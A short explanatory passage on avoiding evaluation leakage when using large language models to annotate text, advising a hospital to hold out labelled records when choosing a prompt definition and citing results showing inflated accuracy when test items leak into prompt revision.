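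The remedy is to hold back some labelled records when choosing a definition. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is necessary even though the model never trains on the labels, because the person choosing the prompt uses them. The hospital could pick a definition using 200 of its 500 records and test it once on the other 300. If it had too few records for a single split, it could repeat both the choosing and the testing over many different splits. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a method of this kind estimated performance to within 0.1 points on average.

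If the hospital shows a chat model the records that the classifier got wrong and asks for a better definition, it can't test the new definition on those records either. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's checks, accuracy was 95.3% when the model revising the prompt had been given the test items, and 73.4% when it hadn't.
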